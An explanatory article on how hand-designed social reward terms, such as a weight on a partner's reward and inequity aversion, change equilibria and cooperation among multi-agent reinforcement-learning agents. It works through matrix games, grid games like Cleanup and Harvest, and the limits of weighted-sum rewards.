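# Rewarding a reinforcement-learning agent for another agent's reward: how hand-designed terms produce cooperation, and where they fail

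## Learning agents, social dilemmas and added reward terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When several agents learn side by side, each for its own reward, they often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than necessary. One remedy is to add a social term to an agent's reward, a term that depends on how much reward the other agents get. The designer chooses its form and size by hand. The reward from the environment alone is called the game reward.

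### Agents that learn from reward

An agent's policy is its rule for acting. For each situation the agent can observe, the policy gives a probability to each available action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the discounted return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, the return is

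r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, so an apple eaten a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one eaten now. This discounting matters for cooperation because the benefits of cooperating tend to arrive late.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Often an agent sees only part of the state, such as a window around its own position. A Markov game with a single state is a matrix game, in which the players choose simultaneously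 and a table gives each player's reward. Agents with identical reward functions form a team, and agents whose rewards always sum to zero are opponents. Social terms are of interest mainly in the wide range of games between these two cases, which Du and colleagues call the mixed-motive setting.

The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Strictly speaking, this is a mistake, because single-agent theory assumes an environment that follows fixed rules, and the other agents change as they learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the treatment is correct when the other agents' policies are fixed and incorrect when all the agents are learning at once. Leibo and colleagues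 knowingly accepted this flaw because they wanted to see what a given learning rule produces among several learners, and because real environments change in the same way.

Where independent learners end up depends on which outcomes are stable. An action is a best response if no other action would earn the player more, given what the others do. It is dominant if it is a best response to everything the others could do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that if independent learners converge on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several, one of which may be worse than another for every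 player.

### Three small games

A social dilemma is a game in which all players do better if all cooperate, yet each has some reason not to. Leibo and colleagues define the two-player case with a list of inequalities. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection, and a higher payoff than cooperating while the other defects. Twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must also exceed the combined payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator, since otherwise the players could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The game must also include at least one of two temptations to defect, greed or fear. Greed means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when the other player cooperates, and fear means that it does so when the other player defects.

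The table gives one player's payoff in two such games. In the Stag Hunt, hunting is the cooperative choice and foraging is the other.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | −2 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant. It yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both greed and fear motivate it. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and two self-interested players therefore get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating.

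In the Stag Hunt, greed gives a player no reason to desert a hunting partner, because foraging yields 1 and hunting together yields 2. But hunting alone yields −2, and this risk is enough to make mutual foraging an equilibrium alongside mutual hunting. If a player expects the other to hunt with probability p, hunting yields 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, on average, so it is better than foraging only if p is above 3/4. A learner that begins undecided, with p near one half, will forage, which gives the other learner less reason to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer used these payoffs for joint hunting and for foraging in their experiments and varied the payoff for hunting alone, which they found affects how often learners reach the better equilibrium.

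The public goods game extends the problem to N players. Each player i starts with one unit and puts any part of it, cᵢ, into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor k, and every player takes an equal share of it whether or not that player contributed. The payoff to player i is

1 − cᵢ + (k/N)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N), where 1 < k < N.

Each unit contributed brings k to the group but only k/N to the player who gave it. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy because k/N is less than 1, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed, because k is more than 1. With five players and k = 2, each player gets 2 if everyone contributes fully and 1 if no one contributes. A lone free-rider among four full contributors gets 2.6 while they get 1.6 each, and a lone full contributor gets 0.4. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*,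 analyse a slightly richer version with two multipliers, the lower of which applies to contributions above a threshold. Setting the two multipliers equal gives the formula above.

Not every definition of a social dilemma covers all of these games. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, require that the players' total payoff rise whenever one of them switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because its total rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as the players switch one at a time. So does the public goods game, where each unit contributed adds k − 1 to the total. The Stag Hunt with a payoff of −2 does not, because the total falls from 2 to −1 when one of two foragers switches to hunting alone. Willis, Du and colleagues also prove that enough reward sharing makes cooperation dominant in every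 game that fits their definition, so the proof does not cover this Stag Hunt.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Matrix games reduce cooperation to a single choice, but Leibo and colleagues argue that in a Markov game it is a property of a whole policy. It can be partial, it takes many steps, and an agent has to learn how to do it. Two grid games have become the standard tests of social reward terms in this setting. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives their rules for groups of five agents.

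In Cleanup, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats in a field. Waste builds up in a body of water some distance away and slows the apples' growth. New waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water, at which point no apples grow. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but this earns no reward and takes them away from the apples. Every episode begins with waste at the 40 per cent limit, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of it.

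Harvest requires restraint rather than work. Eating an apple again gives a reward of 1, and the chance that the apple regrows on each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. With one apple nearby, regrowth therefore takes 200 steps on average, in an episode of 1,000 steps, and a patch that the agents have stripped stays bare for the rest of the episode. The agent that takes the last apple gets the full reward for it, but all the agents lose the apples that could have regrown there.

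In both games, agents can also punish each other by firing a fining beam. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 reward and the target loses 50. A miss has no penalty. Each hit therefore lowers the collective return, the total game reward of all agents over an episode, by 51. A group can eat many apples and still finish with a negative collective return if its members fine one another often enough.

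Nobody can work out the cooperative policies in these games by hand, so Hughes and colleagues checked by experiment that the games are social dilemmas. They altered Cleanup so that some agents could not clean, and Harvest so that some agents could not pick apples where few were left. They then trained agents under these restrictions and compared the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators. Both games passed an N-player version of the fear-and-greed test. Unlike in the small games, defection in these games brings an immediate gain but does its damage later, which makes restraint harder to learn. An agent learning only from its own game reward has to connect an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later.

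Later versions change several of these rules, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test games, Cleanup has seven players, and the beam removes its target from play for 50 steps instead of imposing the fine. Apples regrow more slowly in the suite's version of Harvest. An apple with one neighbour has a 0.001 chance of regrowing at each step, so the average wait is 1,000 steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest, and kept the fine of 1 and 50 in Harvest. Independent learners trained in the same study with a current standard algorithm and no social term rarely cleaned the river.

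### Terms that speed up learning and terms that change the game

Adding terms to the game reward is an old practice called reward shaping. It is usually used to help an agent whose rewards are rare or late. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, and a small bonus for each step in the right direction lets it start learning sooner. But the agent may learn to collect the bonus and neglect the goal.

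Potential-based shaping removes this risk. The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), its potential, and on each move from x to a new state x′ the agent receives the extra reward

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over an episode from x₀ to x_T, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). If every final state has zero potential, this equals −Φ(x₀), which no policy can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, if the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal and γ is 1, each step closer adds 1 and each step away subtracts 1, so walking in a circle adds nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the single-agent result in 1999. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee is for a potential that stays the same throughout training.

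The result also holds for games. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that giving each player its own potential-based term leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. They also proved a converse, that any term without this form may change the equilibria of some game. Garrido-Merchán, citing earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko, notes that shaping can still influence which of several equilibria the learners reach. But defection stays dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a matrix game has only one state and the extra reward is therefore the same whatever the players do.

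A social term is meant to change the set of stable outcomes, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's reward becomes the sum of both players' rewards. With the payoffs above, each player now gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating gives a player 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán writes that changing the reward this way may well be the right engineering decision, but that designers should report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving it.

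An agent's score on its altered reward is a poor measure of success, because the added term can raise that score without making anyone better off in the game. Experimenters therefore train agents on the altered reward and evaluate them on the game reward, usually through the collective return. The converse proved by Lu and colleagues means that a term without the potential-based form can change the equilibria of some game, but it may not change those of the game at hand. For example, a social term with too small a weight leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same single equilibrium.

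### Where social terms come from

The idea that one person's satisfaction may depend on another's payoff comes from economics and psychology, where researchers call it a social preference. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory games such as the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but most people in the experiments that Hughes and colleagues cite offer between 10 and 50 per cent. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 economic model explains such choices by inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either less or more than others. Social psychologists describe people by their social value orientation, meaning how they balance their own outcomes against those of others.

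One early attempt to add a social term to a learning agent's reward was the "social shaping reward" that, according to Lu and colleagues, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman introduced for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2008. Researchers began adding social terms to the rewards of agents built on deep neural networks in the late 2010s. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on a weighted mixture of their own and their partner's reward in 2017, and Hughes and colleagues extended inequity aversion from matrix games to Markov games in 2018. Both forms were still in use in 2026, when Mohamed and colleagues used Cleanup and Harvest to test inequity aversion, social value orientation and a plain bonus for the other agents' success.

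## How a weight on the other's reward changes the game

The simplest social term pays an agent a share of its partner's reward. If agent i earns the game reward Rᵢ and its partner j earns Rⱼ, agent i trains on the mixed reward

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. At α = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally and so tries to raise their total, and at α = 1 it ignores its own reward altogether. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent with α above 0 prosocial.

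With a weight of α on its partner's reward, an agent raises its mixed reward by giving up one unit of its own if its partner gains more than (1 − α)/α units as a result. This threshold is 4 units at α = 0.2, 1.5 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5. Above 0.5 it falls below 1, so the agent will accept some losses larger than the gains they bring its partner. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider weights up to 0.5, and their experiments use only 0 and 0.5.

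The same rate applies over a whole episode. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) shows that, because a mixed reward is a weighted sum, its discounted return equals the same mixture of the separate returns. The paper mixes an agent's own reward with a measure of the whole group's welfare, such as the sum of all rewards. With two agents, full weight on that sum is equivalent to α = 0.5, so weights from different papers are comparable only after conversion.

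### The Prisoner's Dilemma gains an equilibrium

Applying the mixed reward to the two small games from the previous section gives the following table.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| cooperate | defect | 5α | 3α − 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 − 5α | 1 − 3α |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

When both players make the same choice, they earn the same amount, so mixing their rewards changes nothing. The weight affects only the two middle rows, where just one player cooperates.

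In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 5α for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate once the weight α passes 0.4. Facing a defector, it gets 5α for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate once α passes 0.2. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant above 0.4. The threshold is lower against a defector because cooperating helps the partner more for each point the agent gives up. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, a ratio of 1.5, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 4.

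With a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what its partner does. At α = 0.3, for example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, defecting on a cooperator 3.5, cooperating with a defector 1.5 and mutual defection 1. The stable deterministic outcomes are the two in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. The total game reward rises from 2 under mutual defection to 5, but the defector gets all of it. A designer who sets the weight slightly too low may therefore see a large rise in the collective return together with extreme inequality between the agents.

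In general, the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator is the gain from defecting against one (greed, 5 − 3) divided by the gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's (5 − 0). The weight needed to cooperate with a defector is the gain from defecting against one (fear, 1 − 0) divided by the same gap. An equal weighting (α = 0.5) is always enough if each switch to cooperation raises the total reward, because an agent with that weighting prefers whatever raises the total. But both agents need the weight, because a selfish partner still defects and leaves the prosocial agent cooperating alone for a game reward of 0.

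### The Stag Hunt keeps its equilibria

Selfish agents can already settle on mutual hunting in the Stag Hunt, so a social term only has to make that outcome easier to reach. Suppose again that an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p. From the table, hunting is worth 2p + (1 − p)(3α − 2) on average, and foraging is worth p(1 − 3α) + (1 − p). The first is larger when p exceeds

p* = (3 − 3α)/4.

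At α = 0, the threshold is 0.75, as for the selfish agent in the previous section. At α = 1/3 it falls to 0.5, so an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage is indifferent between the two. At α = 0.5 it is 0.375. The threshold falls because a prosocial agent that hunts alone still counts part of the reward its partner gets from foraging, and one that forages while its partner hunts counts part of its partner's loss.

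Mutual foraging remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1. Hunting alone lowers the agents' total reward, so even an agent that values the total will not switch to hunting while the other forages. The weight does change which equilibrium the agents reach from given beliefs about what the other will do.

To analyse this, Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple model of learning. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses its best response, sees what the partner did, and moves its belief in that direction. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt, each sees the other hunting, and the beliefs rise further. If both start below, the agents spiral down to foraging. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shares for the game above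 are:

| Agents with α = 0.5 | Certain to end in hunting | Certain to end in foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| one | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| both | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove the general result for any game in which hunting together pays h, foraging beside a hunter pays c, foraging together pays m and hunting alone pays g, with h > c ≥ m > g. The threshold is

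p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

It falls as α rises, so the basin of mutual hunting grows with either agent's weight. They also prove that there is some weight, at most 1, at which hunting together becomes the only outcome that learning can reach from beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, even if only one agent has that weight. This weight is (m − g)/(c − g). In the game above, c equals m, so the weight is exactly 1 and the guarantee requires an agent that ignores its own reward. The theorem extends to symmetric games with more than two strategies if every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt of this kind.

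By the same formula, the threshold at α = 0.5 is always below one half, however dangerous it is to hunt alone. An agent that weights both rewards equally compares their totals, and a lone hunt gives the same total whichever agent hunts. If the agent thinks the other is equally likely to hunt or forage, the two lone-hunt cases cancel, and its choice depends only on whether hunting together gives a higher total than foraging together.

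### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Making only one agent prosocial can be enough to get both to hunt, because a selfish agent also does best by hunting if it is confident enough that its partner will. Suppose one agent has α = 0.5, its partner is selfish, and each starts with a belief of 0.65 that the other will hunt. Two selfish agents would forage from the start, because their threshold for hunting is 0.75. The prosocial agent's threshold is 0.375, so it hunts while its partner forages. After each round, each agent's belief moves a tenth of the way towards what the other just did. After four rounds, the partner's belief has risen to 0.77 and the prosocial agent's has fallen to 0.43, so both are above their thresholds and both hunt from then on.

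The same pair fails if both beliefs start at 0.5. After three rounds the prosocial agent's belief has fallen to 0.36, just below its threshold, and it stops hunting while its partner's belief is still only 0.64. Two prosocial agents starting at 0.5 would both have hunted from the first round. A single prosocial agent therefore makes cooperation more likely, but its partner must start hunting before it stops, which depends on how fast each of them learns.

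Theory and experiment both show how poor the odds are without such a term. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its reward. They proved an upper limit on the chance that two such learners, starting from random probabilities, reach mutual hunting. Let ε be the gain from hunting beside a hunter divided by the loss from hunting beside a forager. The limit is

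(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²).

For the Stag Hunt above, ε is 1/3 and the limit is 44 per cent, which is 100 minus the 56 per cent in the first row of the table. Tang and colleagues also ran a widely used policy-gradient algorithm on games that give 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging beside a hunter and 1 for foraging together. They set the payoff for hunting alone at −5, −20, −50 and −100. The learners rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the penalty grew. At −100 the limit is about 2 per cent. In that game, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that the other will hunt is above 0.99, while an agent that weights both rewards equally needs a probability of only 0.49.

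Newer agents have the same difficulty. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of agents built on large language models played a repeated Stag Hunt, and 90 per cent of the ordinary training runs ended with both hunting hare, the safe choice, for an average reward of 1.30 each. When one agent instead learned to influence how its partner was learning, with the reward unchanged, the runs consistently ended with both hunting stag, for about 3.96 each.

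### Experiments with two players and five

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained policy-gradient agents on the two-player matrix game, varying the payoff for hunting alone. Giving one agent α = 0.5 worked almost as well as giving it to both, although neither guaranteed a good outcome.

They then placed five agents on a network. Each agent chose to hunt or forage, used that choice against all its neighbours, and received the average or total payoff. In a star network, where four outer agents connect only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. Each outer agent in a star effectively plays a two-player game against the centre. When all five agents were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little effect, and even several might not help. This may be because a selfish agent in the Stag Hunt above hunts only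 if more than three quarters of its neighbours do, and one committed hunter is only a quarter of them.

The weak-link game was even harder. Five players each choose an effort level e from 0 to 5, and player i receives A × (the lowest effort in the group) − eᵢ. If the multiplier A is above 1, every outcome in which all five choose the same level is an equilibrium, and everyone does best when all choose 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer rewarded each prosocial agent with a mix of its own payoff and the group average. They ran each setting 100 times, and coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

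If players begin by choosing at random, raising one's effort from 2 to 3 helps only if all four others choose at least 3, which has a probability of 1/16. A selfish player therefore gains from the extra unit of effort, on average, only if A is above 16. A player that puts equal weights on its own payoff and the group average counts the extra effort as a loss of 0.6 instead of 1, so A must still be above 9.6. The weight lowers the threshold but doesn't change the small chance that the other four will match the effort.

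### Grid games and Escalation Pong

In a Markov game, hunting is a sequence of moves that an agent has to discover. To see whether the matrix results would carry over, Peysakhovich and Lerer built three games for two agents on a grid of five squares by five:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant gives 1 point to the agent that steps on it. A stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent and cannot catch one that keeps moving away.
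- In their version of Harvest, which is unrelated to the five-agent game of the same name, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whichever of them picks it. Waiting pays if the partner also waits.
- In Escalation, both agents earn 1 point each time they step together onto a lit square, after which a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent leaves the path, the game ends and the other agent pays a penalty proportional to the length of the streak.

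A fourth game, Escalation Pong, applied the last idea to the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each hit gave both agents 1 point. When an agent missed the ball, the game ended and its partner received a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far. The agents in all four games learned from the pixels of the board or screen, over 200,000 to 500,000 episodes.

The general pattern held, with agents coordinating less as the risk grew and more when one or both were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured success by the game reward of the agent they controlled. In the two Escalation games, this reward changed gradually with risk and with the number of prosocial agents, because a pair can learn to cooperate for a few steps and then for a few more. In the other two games, pairs tended to learn to coordinate either always or never.

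Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but brought little gain in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to early training, when agents move almost at random. In Harvest they often find mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone and is hurt, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to keep its partner from being gored. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt because they almost never stepped on the stag together while exploring.

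Tang and colleagues found a similar limit in Monster-Hunt, their adaptation of the Markov Stag Hunt. Agents received 5 each for catching the monster together and 2 for an apple, and lost 2 for meeting the monster alone. One training method scored significantly higher than several others, including one that gave both agents the shared reward. The higher-scoring method trained many pairs of agents, each with randomly drawn rewards for the three events, kept the pair that scored best under the original rewards, and trained that pair further on the original rewards. A random draw can make meeting the monster alone harmless or even rewarding, so that agents stop avoiding the monster before they have learned to catch it together, whereas under the shared reward a lone meeting is still a loss for both agents.

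Hand-designed terms can also change which equilibrium agents are likely to reach in settings that weren't designed as test games. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) added a bonus to the rewards of agents that act for people in an energy market. The bonus depended on whether the agent cooperated and whether its cost was below the average. Agents without the bonus tended towards the equilibrium that was worse for the group, and adding it made them reach the best one more often.

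### Turning Pong from competition to cooperation

The version of Pong that Peysakhovich and Lerer used came from an earlier study of how behaviour changes as the reward is varied in steps. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained two independent agents that saw only the screen. The agent that let the ball past always received −1, and the agent that scored received ρ. The experimenters varied ρ from 1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalises both agents equally whenever the ball goes out of play.

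Mixing the rewards of ordinary Pong would not have produced cooperation. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a weight of α on the other's reward multiplies every reward by 1 − 2α. The best way to play stays the same below α = 0.5, and at 0.5 every reward is zero. But the lower half of the range of ρ does match a mixed reward if the original game gives a player −1 for conceding and 0 for scoring. Mixing then gives −(1 − α) for conceding and −α for scoring, which is the same, apart from overall scale, as setting ρ = −α/(1 − α).

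The table lists these equivalent weights beside measurements from the 2015 preprint by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues. Each measurement is an average over ten games after training. Bounces off the walls are a rough sign of aggressive play, because angled shots are harder to return.

| ρ | Equivalent α | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
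| −0.25 | 0.20 | 5.2 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 6.2 | 0.38 |
| −0.75 | 0.43 | 409.5 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 654.7 | 0.01 |

At ρ = 1 the agents averaged 7.2 hits per point. The average stayed below ten until ρ reached −0.75, when it rose about sixtyfold. In the most successful rallies, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across, where random movements could push them off course in only one direction. The averages at −0.75 and −1 vary widely from game to game because the agents did not do this in every rally.

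Tampuu and colleagues point out that keeping the ball in play forever is the best strategy at every value of ρ between −1 and 0. Even a small weight therefore makes endless rallies worthwhile for players that never miss. Agents that do miss may do better by competing for the smaller penalty, and they stop competing only when the two penalties are nearly equal. The weight at which agents learn to cooperate can therefore be well above the weight that makes cooperation worthwhile in principle.

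As a side effect, the agents learned not to serve when the reward for scoring was zero or negative, because a new rally could only bring losses. Play then resumed only when a random action happened to launch the ball. In most of these settings, this took about 400 frames on average, compared with about 114 for the agents at ρ = 1, which did serve.

### What a prosocial weight can cost

Peysakhovich and Lerer list several drawbacks of making an agent prosocial. If the game, or part of it, is not a Stag Hunt, the weight may create new equilibria that are worse for the prosocial agent, and in a social dilemma its partner may exploit it. The weight can also slow learning. When an agent has little influence on the others' payoffs, most of the variation in their rewards is unrelated to its actions, so adding those rewards to its own makes it harder to tell which actions worked.

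The argument for a single prosocial agent also assumes that its partner can learn to hunt. If the partner never adapts, an agent that keeps hunting collects the penalty and would do better to forage. Even a partner that has learned to hunt may sometimes fail to turn up. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested this in a Stag Hunt on a 9×9 grid by disturbing the partner's behaviour after training. Agents that had learned to hunt stag lost reward sharply as the disturbance grew, while more risk-averse agents that had settled on hare kept most of theirs. A social term can therefore help agents reach the better equilibrium without making that equilibrium any safer.

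When the weight α is close to 1, an agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair. Keeping α at or below 0.5 prevents one form of this problem, because the agent then gives up reward only if the pair's total reward rises.

### Outcomes that a weighted sum never ranks first

Combining rewards in a weighted sum also limits which outcomes a designer can reach by choosing α. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome gives one agent more without giving another less, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto front. Ivanov and colleagues note that a weighted sum of rewards cannot find points in concave parts of the front.

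Suppose the payoff to a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 10 instead of 5. The possible reward pairs are then (3, 3), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1), and the first three are Pareto-optimal. A mixed reward with weight α on the second agent values those three at 3, 10(1 − α) and 10α. One of the last two values is always at least 5, so no weight ranks (3, 3) highest. On a graph with one agent's reward on each axis, outcomes of equal value lie on a straight line. As that line moves towards higher values, the last outcome it touches is (10, 0) or (0, 10), because (3, 3) lies below the segment joining those two points. At α = 0.5 the two unequal outcomes tie, and even a slight change in the weight breaks the tie.

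Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) described this limit for single agents with several goals in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested such agents again on tasks that included one with a concave front, in which a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. They trained agents with eleven pairs of weights and found that methods that combine the goals into one number favoured certain regions of the front and often lost good solutions found during training.

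Agents can combine outcomes by tossing a coin. A toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each agent 5 on average, which is better for both than (3, 3). *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when a single decision-maker can randomise, the Pareto front lies on the boundary of a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies, so it has no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), however, gives an example with deterministic policies where weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal choices. Two separate agents also need a way to coordinate the coin toss or take turns, and a weight of 0.5 gives them no reason to divide the turns fairly, because every division has the same total.

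The second qualification is that independent learners settle on equilibria, which may not be the outcomes any agent values most. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes dominant for each agent once α passes 0.7. Two such agents end up at (3, 3), even though each would prefer to cooperate alone while its partner took 10. Because they value each other's reward above their own, they reach the fair outcome, but their total is 6 when 10 was available. The limit applies fully when both agents maximise the same weighted sum, as they do at α = 0.5.

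Two agents trained on a fully shared reward sometimes let one of them collect everything. Tang and colleagues saw this in a version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by absorbing smaller ones. Under their rules, a player was rewarded for the mass it ate and not penalized for the mass it lost. With a fully shared reward, the smaller agent rarely hunted and waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Ivanov and colleagues likewise found that fully social agents could concentrate all the reward in one agent, while agents that put some weight on their own reward did not make this sacrifice. In some cases the less social agents also earned a higher total reward.

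A designer who wants the outcomes in the dent can replace the weighted sum with the Chebyshev method, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes. The method takes an ideal point, where every goal has its best possible value, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 7 at (3, 3) and 10 at either unequal outcome, so (3, 3) ranks first among the four.

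A designer can also have agents maximise the reward of the worst-off agent. Ivanov and colleagues show that the result depends on when the designer takes the minimum. If two agents take turns eating apples, the lower of their rewards is zero at every step, so an agent trained on that minimum learns nothing from this fair arrangement. Taking the minimum of their expected long-run returns avoids the problem, because the shares then need to be fair only on average.

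## Terms that respond to inequality and timing

A mixed reward puts the same weight on a partner's reward whether the partner is richer or poorer than the agent. Inequity aversion makes the weight depend on who is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), state it as a formula. If N players earn R₁ to R_N, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0),

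where both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far player i is behind those who earned more, and the second how far it is ahead of those who earned less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the strength of the term independent of the size of the group. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

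Suppose three agents earn 8, 4 and 2, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Each unit of shortfall then subtracts 0.5 from an agent's reward, and each unit of lead subtracts 0.25.

| Game reward | Total shortfall | Total lead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

The richest agent would still not give a unit to the poorest. It would lose 1 unit of reward, and shrinking its total lead over the others by 3 would reduce its inequality penalty by only 0.75. It would give the unit away if b were above 2/3. With two agents, the threshold is 0.5.

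In a two-player game, the formula is a mixed reward whose weight on the partner's reward changes sign depending on which agent is ahead. An agent that is ahead values the outcome at (1 − b)Rᵢ + bRⱼ, which is the mixed reward with α = b. An agent that is behind values it at (1 + a)Rᵢ − aRⱼ, so it gains when its partner loses. With a = 4, an agent that is behind will give up 1 unit of its own reward to reduce its partner's by more than 1.25.

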